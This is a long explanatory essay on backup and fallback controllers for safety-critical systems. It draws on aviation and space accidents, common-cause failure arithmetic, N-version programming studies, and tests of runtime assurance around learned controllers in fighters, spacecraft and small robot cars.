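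On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false spikes. The flight computers were supposed to compare the three units and ignore the odd one out. When a value jumped, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported in 2011 that this usually worked very well, but that a second spike could get through if it arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. When that happened on Flight 72, the computers pitched the aircraft down as if it were close to a stall. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt. The Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, so a fault that depends on a rare combination of inputs can go unnoticed through long ordinary use.

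Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS that adjusted the tail to lower the nose at high angles of attack. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

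During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The system could also activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. A single sensor fault could therefore trigger this protection repeatedly until the crew could no longer control the aircraft. The pilots could switch off the electric motor that moved the tail, as a Lion Air crew had done the day before the first crash, but they first had to work out what was happening while several other alarms were going off.

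### Cross-checks, limited authority and what they cost

Before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration required Boeing to have MCAS compare both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight. This would have prevented MCAS from acting on the false readings in both accidents. However, one broken sensor now removes the protection MCAS provides, because comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right.

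A third sensor makes a majority vote possible, though Qantas Flight 72 had three and the flaw was in the program that compared them. Extra sensors also cost money, and Yatbaz and colleagues note that carmakers can't always justify adding them just for monitoring. Comparing different quantities that should agree is sometimes cheaper. Lunney's team did this when they used the oxygen tank's temperature to check its pressure.

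The FAA also required Boeing to limit MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack became too high, and to make sure pilots could always overcome it with the control column. These limits make a false alarm much less dangerous, but they also leave the system less able to respond to a real one. A driverless car has nobody on board to overpower a mistaken fallback, so the limit would have to be in the fallback itself.

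For a car, a weaker fallback has to act earlier. If the fallback could use only half the braking force, the monitor would have to predict danger from about twice as far away. Its information is usually worse at that distance, so it might produce more false alarms.

A better compromise is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Synergistic Simplex, for example, eases off the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane and brakes fully only for one straight ahead. A weak input monitor could also trigger a milder response. If the monitor gives a false alarm every second, the car can't sensibly brake for each one, but it could drive more slowly if the alarm rate kept rising for several minutes.

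## Do the main system and its backup fail separately?

Switching to the fallback in time does not help if whatever stopped the learned controller also stopped the fallback. These common-cause failures are easy to leave out of a safety calculation because the calculation looks complete without them.

### Why multiplying two failure rates misleads

Suppose a main system fails once in every 10,000 times it has to work, and its backup fails once in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the other more likely, the chance that both fail is the product of the two rates, or one in ten million.

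Now suppose that 5% of the main system's failures also disable the backup. The chance that both fail becomes

0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.0000051

That is about 5.1 in a million, about fifty times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failures, so a better backup hardly helps. Making the backup ten times as reliable would only lower the figure to 5.0 in a million, while cutting shared failures from 5% to 1% would lower it to 1.1.

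Two controllers can fail together even if they have no part and no bug in common. Imagine a car with a neural network and a fallback that brakes, on roads that are icy for 1% of trips:

| | Icy trips | Other trips |
|---|---|---|
| Network endangers the car | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fallback can't save it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Averaged over all trips, the network endangers the car on about 2 in 10,000, and the fallback would fail on about 2 in 1,000. Multiplying those averages gives 4 crashes in ten million trips. The true figure is about 100 in ten million, 25 times higher, because ice makes both failures more likely on the same trips.

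The same thing happens with programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some demands are harder than others, so when one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is the product of their average chances of failure plus a covariance term, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both programs.

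That extra term is very hard to estimate. Prokop (2022), in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence*, quotes the aviation software standard DO-178C, which says that the degree of difference between two programs "is not usually measurable". Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, write that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. Joint failures would be too rare to observe in any practical test.

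### Ariane 5: the same software twice

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, even though the part that failed had a backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran the same software alongside it, ready to take over.

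Both units were still running a routine that aligned their sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it from the older Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5, a number related to that speed grew too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The software treated this as a fault and shut each unit down.

The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed within about a tenth of a second for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

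The hardware in both units was working. The Inquiry Board blamed a design culture that considered only random hardware failures. Shutting down one unit and using the other makes sense if a chip breaks, but it doesn't help if the software is wrong, because the other unit has the same error.

A second team writing its own software might have stored the number differently and saved the rocket. But it would have worked from the same specification, which told programmers to stop the processor after any such error. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so the second team would have had no better information about how fast the rocket would fly.

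Extra copies also don't help when software keeps running but gives wrong answers, because every copy gives the same wrong answer. Prokop describes a NASA study of 24 software incidents, 20 of them in aerospace, in which 88% involved wrong output and 12% involved software that stopped. The team collected notable incidents, so these aren't failure rates for software in general, but they suggest that a backup that takes over only when the main system stops will miss many failures.

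### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams write their own programs from the same specification, and the machine uses the majority answer. This assumes that the programs fail independently, so two of them will rarely be wrong together. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

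Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million cases.

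Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict about 127 if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification or the teaching at one university, since the shared faults appeared at both universities. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

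Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several former students objected. They called the programming process casual and argued that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. They also said that identical faults had been rare in a UCLA study of six programs.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA study that one of the critics had worked on. It tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. I think this settles that separate teams are not enough to guarantee independence, although the programs in all of these experiments were short and written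 by students.

Voting still removed more than nine-tenths of the failures in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while groups of three that voted failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once, so a calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

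People are asking this question again because language models can write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with many versions of the same program. Ten programs from one language model could easily share more mistakes than ten written by students on opposite sides of a continent, so the lower price doesn't make it any safer to assume that the versions fail independently.

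### The Space Shuttle's separate backup

Four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran identical flight software from IBM, and a fifth ran backup software from another company, Rockwell. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that engineers added the backup because a single software error could affect all four main computers, and because they worried about the main system's complexity.

The backup had its own programmers and operating system. But according to Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, it shared the main software's requirements, programming language, compiler and type of computer. It also depended on the main computers to fetch sensor readings, and it monitored this traffic so that it would be ready when the astronauts switched to it.

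A failing main system might have fed the backup bad data. To prevent this, the backup stopped reading from any data line on which the main computers fetched data at an unexpected time. About 20 minutes before the planned first launch, on 10 April 1981, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup, but it wouldn't synchronize with the main computers. The main computers had run for almost 30 hours without apparent trouble, so nearly everyone suspected the backup.

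The bug was in the main software. When the first computer started up, it was supposed to read the time from its clock. A programming change two years earlier had made it read the time of a scheduled task instead, which was slightly in the future. This did no harm until another change, about a year before the flight, moved that task a little later. From then on, each start-up had a 1 in 67 chance of making nearly all the main software run one cycle late. When that happened, the backup treated the few tasks that ran on time as early and ignored the data lines they used.

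Restarting the computers cleared the problem, and the Shuttle launched two days late. The bug was not dangerous in itself and might have gone unnoticed without the backup. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup made the Shuttle more reliable overall, because it also made the system more complex. But almost everyone who worked on the main software felt more comfortable having the backup.

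The backup gave NASA real protection against a bug in IBM's code, but it also introduced a new possible failure, a timing mismatch between the two systems. A fallback for a learned controller carries a similar risk wherever it relies on data that the controller's software has collected or prepared.

### One simple program or several complex ones

Separate versions also cost money that a company could spend on checking one version properly. In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", Sha examined how reliability depends on both complexity and the effort available. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, gives the argument as a formula. It assumes that complex programs have more bugs, that the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and that every budget is limited. The chance that a program runs for a time t without failing is

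R = e^(−kCt/E)

The failure rate is kC/E, where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity therefore doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

Take a program that fails once in ten years, on average, when it gets the whole budget. The table compares ways of spending that budget by the chance of getting through one year. The last column shows what happens if effort is less effective than Sha assumed, and the failure rate falls only with its square root:

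| Design, for the same total effort | Sha's formula | Square-root version |
|---|---|---|
| One complex program | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Three complex programs, majority vote | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| Three complex programs, perfect monitor | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| One complex program and a backup a tenth as complex, perfect monitor | 99.6% | 99.8% |

By Sha's formula, three programs that share the budget and vote do worse than one, but they do better if the formula uses the square root of effort. Because the relation between effort and reliability is assumed rather than measured, this is a weak argument against having several versions. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, by Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, also considers a benefit that the formula leaves out: nobody knows at the start of a project how reliable a program will be, and a second version reduces the risk of depending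 on a bad one.

The simple backup does better in both columns. Part of its advantage comes from the monitor, since a vote needs two working programs whereas a perfect monitor needs only one. But the simple backup still does better than three complex programs with the same monitor. These figures assume independent failures. If 5% of the main program's failures also disable the simple backup, its figure drops from 99.6% to 98.8%, which is still far better than one program alone.

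The result depends on finding a safety task that is much simpler than the main one, which is realistic in at least one industry. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, report that the safety systems at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant had tens of thousands of lines of code, while the control system had hundreds of thousands. They add that the work of verifying a program can grow exponentially with its size. But a reactor's safety system mostly has to shut the reactor down, and landing an aircraft is a harder task for a fallback.

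### A backup that may be perfect

A sufficiently simple backup might have no dangerous faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby show that, because of this possibility, we can multiply the main system's probability of failure by the probability that the backup is imperfect, but not by the backup's failure rate.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The other was hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby call a backup perfect if its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it operates. Their argument has four steps:

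1. The pair fails only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect backup never fails, so the pair can fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
4. The backup is either perfect or not, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. Knowing that it is imperfect therefore tells us nothing about whether the main system will fail on a particular demand.

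It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

where p is the probability that the main system fails on a demand and q is the probability that the backup is imperfect. Hard demands no longer spoil the multiplication, because step 3 has already assumed that an imperfect backup fails on every demand that defeats the main system.

This holds when p and q are known, but people have to estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. If the main system fails a test because its designers misread the safety requirements, the backup's designers may have misread them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both systems, which makes the bound roughly C + p × q. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p and 1 in 100 for q, which gives a bound of about 2 in 100,000.

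About 30,000 realistic, random trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the first system's probability of failure per demand, p, is below 1 in 10,000.

The second number needs different evidence. Littlewood and Rushby want a precise specification that captures the safety requirement, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests with no failures. One failure would show that the backup is imperfect and invalidate the claim. They consider values of q between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assigning them. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to backups that are only "quasi-perfect".

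A backup can also act when it shouldn't, and the bound doesn't cover this. The lunar module's abort guidance system did so on Apollo 10, a year before Apollo 13. In an incident Prokop lists, someone accidentally switched the system to automatic. It turned the lander to find the command module, and the lander tumbled end over end until the commander took manual control. Littlewood and Rushby ask for separate evidence that a monitor won't trigger needlessly, and for stronger evidence where a needless takeover would be dangerous.

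### What learned and fallback controllers still share

A neural network and a hand-written braking program are about as different as two controllers can be. A network is unlikely to contain the cosine mistake that four of Knight and Leveson's programmers made. But the two controllers still belong to the same machine and usually come from the same company:

| Shared by both controllers | How one fault could defeat both |
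|---|---|
| Sensors | Mud covers the only camera facing forward |
| Actuators | The fallback commands full braking through the same worn brakes |
| Power | A blown fuse stops both computers |
| Processor | The network's software crashes the computer that also runs the fallback |
| Specification | It leaves out a situation, so neither controller handles it |
| Designers' assumptions | Engineers train the network and prove the fallback safe using one simulator, in which the tyres grip too well |

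A second sensor, battery or computer can deal with much of the first four rows, though it adds expense and weight. The connections still need checking. The lunar module had its own charged batteries, but the normal way to switch them on depended on the command module's failed main bus B. Some parts, such as a car's set of tyres, can't sensibly be doubled.

Extra hardware doesn't help with the last two rows. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, when two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. The computer in use was calculating correct commands but couldn't send them. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its alerts unless both computers had failed.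 The designers had assumed that a computer rated healthy would be working, and that assumption disabled both the fuel control and its independent check.

On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the monitor worked as designed. Its designers had assumed that an aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees a second, so the monitor treated any faster reading as a sign of faulty electronics. When the aircraft stalled and did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

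A second neural network used as the check has many of the same faults as the first, which a simple fallback avoids. *GURU* warns that when one language model reviews another, the two often share a training history and blind spots.

### Does cheaper proof make simplicity less necessary?

Much of the case for a simple fallback is that people can prove only small programs correct, but that limit may not last. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make proofs far cheaper. A language model's mistakes would hardly matter, he argued, because a proof checker, which is a small and verified program, rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

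If proving programs correct took less work, engineers could verify a larger fallback that steers to the roadside instead of stopping in its lane. Code length would then be a weaker reason to keep the fallback simple.

However, a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. That is fairly easy to write for a property such as "this program never crashes with a memory error", but much harder for a car's "don't hit anyone", which depends on what the sensors can detect, how the tyres grip and what pedestrians may do. A more capable fallback needs a longer specification, and people still have to judge whether it matches real driving conditions. A simpler fallback makes that easier, even if a computer checks every line of the code.

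A proof that the number would always fit into 16 bits might not have saved Ariane 5. To write it, engineers would have had to state how fast the rocket could travel, and someone might have noticed that the figure came from Ariane 4. If nobody had noticed, the proof would have been valid, but the rocket would still have broken up.

Proof also does not reduce the failures that the two systems share. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, if a proof lowers the chance that the backup is imperfect from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the bound on the chance that both systems fail falls from about 20 in a million to 10.1 in a million. Causes common to both systems account for 10 of the remaining 10.1.

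## How have fallback controllers performed in tests and in flight?

The best evidence that an automatic fallback can save lives comes from fighter jets with human pilots. A neural network has also flown a fighter, but its fallback was a human, who never had to take over. Most cases of a simple program taking over from a learned controller come from laboratories, with small machines moving slowly.

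### Pulling up before the ground

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out, become disoriented or get absorbed in another task. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes, and it entered service on F-16s in late 2014.

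The system uses the aircraft's position, a stored terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict a collision with the ground. If it predicts one, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times normal gravity. It waits because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and frequent interruptions would be a nuisance. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system.

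A rough calculation shows how much height this takes. Near the bottom of a 5g pull-up, about 4g is left to bend the aircraft's path upward. At speed v, the path is roughly a circle of radius v²/(4g), which is about 3,500 feet at 400 knots. Levelling out from a 60-degree dive takes a height of half that radius, or about 1,800 feet. If the roll takes a second, the aircraft loses another 600 feet before the pull-up starts. Doubling the speed would quadruple the pull-up height, so the system can't use one fixed altitude as its trigger.

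Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g and more than 400 knots, and the F-16 went into a dive, falling from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned the student, and the instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the jet would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

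The voice warning and the instructor's warning both came in time, but the student was unconscious and couldn't respond. Auto GCAS worked because it could start the recovery without the student's input. Lockheed adds that the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the student helped with the end of the recovery.

Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests resembled real emergencies, the system fails less than about once in 560 attempts, with 95% confidence.

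### How many lives has it saved?

Castrejon, in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, and Lockheed both give the Air Force's figure of 13 lives and 12 aircraft saved. As late as 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon install the system on its F-16s.

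One count is higher because it includes three disputed incidents involving another fighter, the F-22. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted all three as rescues and put the total at 15 people. Lockheed considered only one of the three definite. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* attributes the disagreement partly to different conclusions within the Defense Department. Adding the F-22 pilots to the latest F-16 figure would give 14 people by Lockheed's standard and 16 by the Safety Center's.

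Counting rescues requires judging whether each aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when the pilot might have pulled up a second later. The count also isn't a success rate, since it leaves out needless pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but 13 rescues can't establish a figure that precise.

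A human pilot was the main controller in every one of these rescues. Auto GCAS is therefore stronger evidence for combining a monitor with a simple fallback than for using that combination with a neural network, although the physics of the pull-up would be the same with a network flying.

A fallback might have to act more often for a learned controller than for a human pilot. Human pilots rarely get within seconds of the ground by mistake, and the system made only a dozen confirmed rescues across more than 600 F-16s. A badly trained network might dive too low on every flight, and a flaw in the fallback that shows up once in 1,000 pull-ups would then matter much more. A pilot can also override a needless pull-up caused by an error in the terrain map, or help with a recovery, as the student did in 2016.

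### A neural network in a fighter

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency behind the tests, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. In autumn 2023 it flew practice dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as the first between an AI-flown jet and human pilots.

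Engineers set limits for the X-62A's learned controller that were narrower than the aircraft's own, such as a lower maximum speed. If the aircraft went outside those narrower limits, a monitor would hand control to a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the learned controller themselves.

The pilots on board never had to take over from the AI during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the program made 21 test flights, with the jets passing less than half a mile apart at 1,200 mph. The 310th Space Wing reports that on a later flight against a simulated opponent, with the Secretary of the Air Force in the front seat, neither person on board touched the controls.

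These flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres without alarming experienced test pilots. They are much weaker evidence about how often it would go wrong. Even if all 21 flights had been identical trials, their success would show, with 95% confidence, only that a safety pilot would have to step in on fewer than about 13% of flights. They weren't identical, because the team kept changing the software. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety system with letting engineers update a learned controller and fly it again within hours.

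That is a benefit of having a fallback, even an unused one. But a flight without a takeover can't show that a takeover would have worked. Two jets approaching head-on at a closing speed of 1,200 mph would cover half a mile in 1.5 seconds. In that time, a safety pilot would have to notice a wrong turn, disconnect the learned controller and steer away. The pilots may well have been able to do this, especially with the limits set conservatively, but the dogfights didn't test it.

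In Auto GCAS a program rescues a human, while on the X-62A a human stands ready to rescue a program. The F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested blended commands also had a human as its main controller. None of the three is a case of a simple program rescuing a fighter from a neural network.

### Learned control in orbit

Spacecraft have carried learned controllers more recently, in much gentler conditions. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used a network trained by trial and error to move Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about a foot wide that floats inside the International Space Station. In October 2025 a team at the University of Würzburg used a network to turn InnoCube, a satellite small enough to carry by hand, to a chosen orientation in about nine minutes.

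A Stanford team also tested a learned model on Astrobee, using it only to suggest routes. A conventional program then turned each suggestion into a path that met the safety limits. The team tried 18 routes with and without the model's suggestions, which cut planning time by roughly half. The obstacles were virtual, a second robot was available, and operators could stop a run at any time.

None of the three tested a takeover, but they show that networks trained on the ground can work in weightlessness, which is hard to reproduce on Earth. The controllers could make mistakes without a fallback being urgently needed, because a small satellite usually comes to no harm if it points the wrong way for a few minutes, and a slow robot with virtual obstacles has little to hit.

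The Stanford arrangement may be the easiest to extend to riskier work, because a bad suggestion from the model only wastes time as long as the conventional program checks every path.

### Small cars that needed constant rescuing

Laboratory tests have produced many more takeovers. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues put a Simplex design around four learned controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Two were networks trained to imitate a conventional driving program, one using camera images and the other lidar. The other two, a lidar network and a simpler linear formula, learned by trial and error to get round the track quickly. The learned controllers only steered, while a conventional program held the speed constant.

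Twenty times a second, the monitor calculated every position the car could reach within the next second if it kept its current steering angle. If any of those positions touched a wall or a traffic cone, a simple program took over and steered toward open gaps. The learned controller regained control only after its commands had passed the check for 1.25 seconds.

The car crashed in 93 (6.5%) of 1,440 simulated runs, each lasting up to a minute. More than half of those crashes happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with the two imitating networks. The team eliminated these crashes in later runs by having the monitor look further ahead.

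The monitor's calculation had a mathematical proof, but the complete design did not, because nobody had proved that the gap-following fallback could always prevent a crash. The monitor checked whether the learned controller's command would cause a crash within a second. It did not check whether the fallback could still prevent one, so the car could reach a position from which a crash was unavoidable, as Musau and colleagues acknowledge.

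The team then drove a real car for 80 runs without a collision. This looks better than the simulation, but the real runs left out both the cones and the highest speed. The learned controllers also did little of the driving. The table gives the average share of the time each one had control at 1 m/s:

| Learned controller | Simulation, with cones | Simulation, no cones | Real car, no cones |
|---|---|---|---|
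| Camera network, imitation | 54% | 79% | 10% |
| Lidar network, imitation | 61% | 95% | 14% |
| Lidar network, trial and error | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Linear formula, trial and error | 46% | 50% | 24% |

(The figures for the real car are from the runs that gave the monitor up to 25 milliseconds for each check.)

The main reason was that most of the real track was less than a metre wide, while the simulated one was at least two metres wide. At 1 m/s, a car travels a metre in a second, so holding its steering for that long on a narrow, winding track often takes it into a wall. The learned controller might have turned in time, but the monitor did not account for that. The controllers also drove worse on the real car than in the simulation where they were trained.

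The 80 safe runs are therefore mostly evidence about the gap-following program, which drove at least three-quarters of the time. At that rate, a learned controller would get very little use. Musau and colleagues also give no crash rate for the learned controllers driving alone, so readers can't work out how many crashes the fallback prevented.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, focused on keeping the learned controller's software from interfering with the fallback. They ran both on one chip under a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network on an ordinary operating system, and another ran the monitor and fallback.

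The first test used a motorized arm that balanced a pole upright. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of it. The monitor switched to a simple controller, which steadied the pole, and then switched back to the network. The program had to send a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the network's slowest response took 3.976 milliseconds, which left a margin of less than 1%.

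To save computing time, the monitor checked only whether the pole's current state was recoverable and did not check the next state. A single bad command could therefore have moved the pole too far to recover before the monitor reacted. The team says this never happened in its experiments but recommends that other designers allow for it. The estimated recoverable region was well inside the true one, which gave some protection.

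The second machine was a wheeled rover that followed a 20-metre course through the laboratory's corridors. Its safety program limited the rover's speed near walls and stopped it if it got too close. The network finished a normal run without a safety stop, so the team introduced hazards to test the program. They threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the program ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still reached the end after the program slowed it near the walls several times.

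The demonstrations are good evidence that the mechanism works, but Nesti and colleagues give no collision or takeover rates. Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with the company that makes the hypervisor. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason for another laboratory to repeat them with more runs.

### Counting takeovers instead of flights

The best way to judge a fallback is to count how many times it has taken over in realistic conditions and how many of those takeovers failed. It takes about 3,000 takeovers without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. Testing of Auto GCAS produced more than half that number. In the X-62A dogfights, the safety pilots never took over. The small cars must have had a great many takeovers, but they drove at walking pace, and their monitor was given the position of every wall and cone in advance. A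 full-sized car would have to detect obstacles with its own sensors.

Engineers can test a fallback without waiting for the learned controller to fail, by replacing the controller's commands with bad ones, as Nesti's team did when it doubled the rover's speed. These tests are easier to run in simulation than in an aircraft, but the Auto GCAS testers still completed 1,670 pull-ups. Engineers would find out far more about the fallback from a similar campaign with a learned controller flying the aircraft than from another hundred uneventful flights.

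Bad commands that engineers choose for a test may be easier to catch than those a network produces. A command to double the speed is obvious, but a network might fail through a series of small errors that each look reasonable. Testers could reduce this problem by replaying failures the network has made in simulation.

Nearly all of these results come from the organizations that built or sponsored the systems. Developers may be tempted to publish the good runs, but the bias doesn't always go the expected way. In the F-22 dispute, Lockheed counted fewer rescues than the Air Force did. Outside testers with access to records of failed and needless takeovers would help more than a longer list of successes.

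### What aviation rules require

Aviation already has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269, which the standards body ASTM first published in 2017 for drones with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft second edition, which several of them helped write.

Under the draft, designers first work out how reliable the complex function would have to be without a fallback. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet that level. If a neural network does a job whose failure could destroy the aircraft, all three must meet the strictest requirements. The fallback may fly less well than the network, but it must work safely wherever the network operates.

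The draft also requires a monitor that can detect the complex function's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition in which the function will operate. If either is missing for a condition, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation in that condition. The small racing car would not have met this requirement, because its fallback couldn't recover from every position the car might reach.

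The draft says the safety components may not rely directly on unverified data. But its diagram sent the complex function's commands straight to the monitor and the switch, and the working group was still discussing whether to check those commands first. The draft lets the designer choose how to build each part, so following it doesn't by itself show that a particular monitor is good enough.

One of its examples is a machine-learning autopilot for a small aircraft, with an automatic fallback and the pilot as a second one. The second fallback may not be available in the air taxis that several companies want to build. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) note that plans for such aircraft often assume the person on board isn't an expert pilot. With funding from NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration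 (FAA), they worked through the design of an imaginary electric aircraft, but did not fly one. They considered run-time assurance a possible route to certification.

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, compared a neural controller and safety filter with the US military's airworthiness criteria. They examined the two sections most relevant to autonomous control and found two criteria that would be hard to meet by checking the network directly:

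- One requires engineers to show that the software doesn't contribute to hazards. The filter could satisfy this only in part, because it prevents only the hazards that its designers turned into safety limits.
- The other requires a plan for verifying every function. The team thought that a careful argument about the filter could satisfy this in full.

The argument needs a lot of evidence, including reviews of the aircraft model, limits on disturbances such as wind, and tests of unusual cases. It was also a paper exercise using a generic design, so it shows what an application might look like but does not show that the military would accept one.

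In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA proposes starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in flight. The first kind is easier to assess because engineers can test the same version that will fly.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for networks that learn from recorded data, and left training by trial and error for later. The guidance would not have covered the networks that steered the Würzburg satellite and Nesti's rover, because engineers trained both by trial and error. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation, running into 2026, on turning its work on trustworthy AI into formal specifications.

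## What happens when the backup cannot finish the job?

Apollo 13 coasted for most of its trip home, so when the lunar module couldn't do something the crew needed, engineers in Houston usually had hours or days to find another way. A driverless car that stops in traffic also needs people to finish the job, but they may have only seconds, and hundreds of other cars may need them at the same moment.

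### How much time a failure leaves

Even Apollo 13's crew had no time to improvise in the last 14 minutes of the flight, as the command module descended from the top of the atmosphere to the sea. Goodman reports that planners had prepared for the crew losing both the guidance system and the separate entry monitor during those minutes. In that case, the crew would have used a simple gauge and the roll display to hold a steady 4g, and a ship was waiting where they would have landed.

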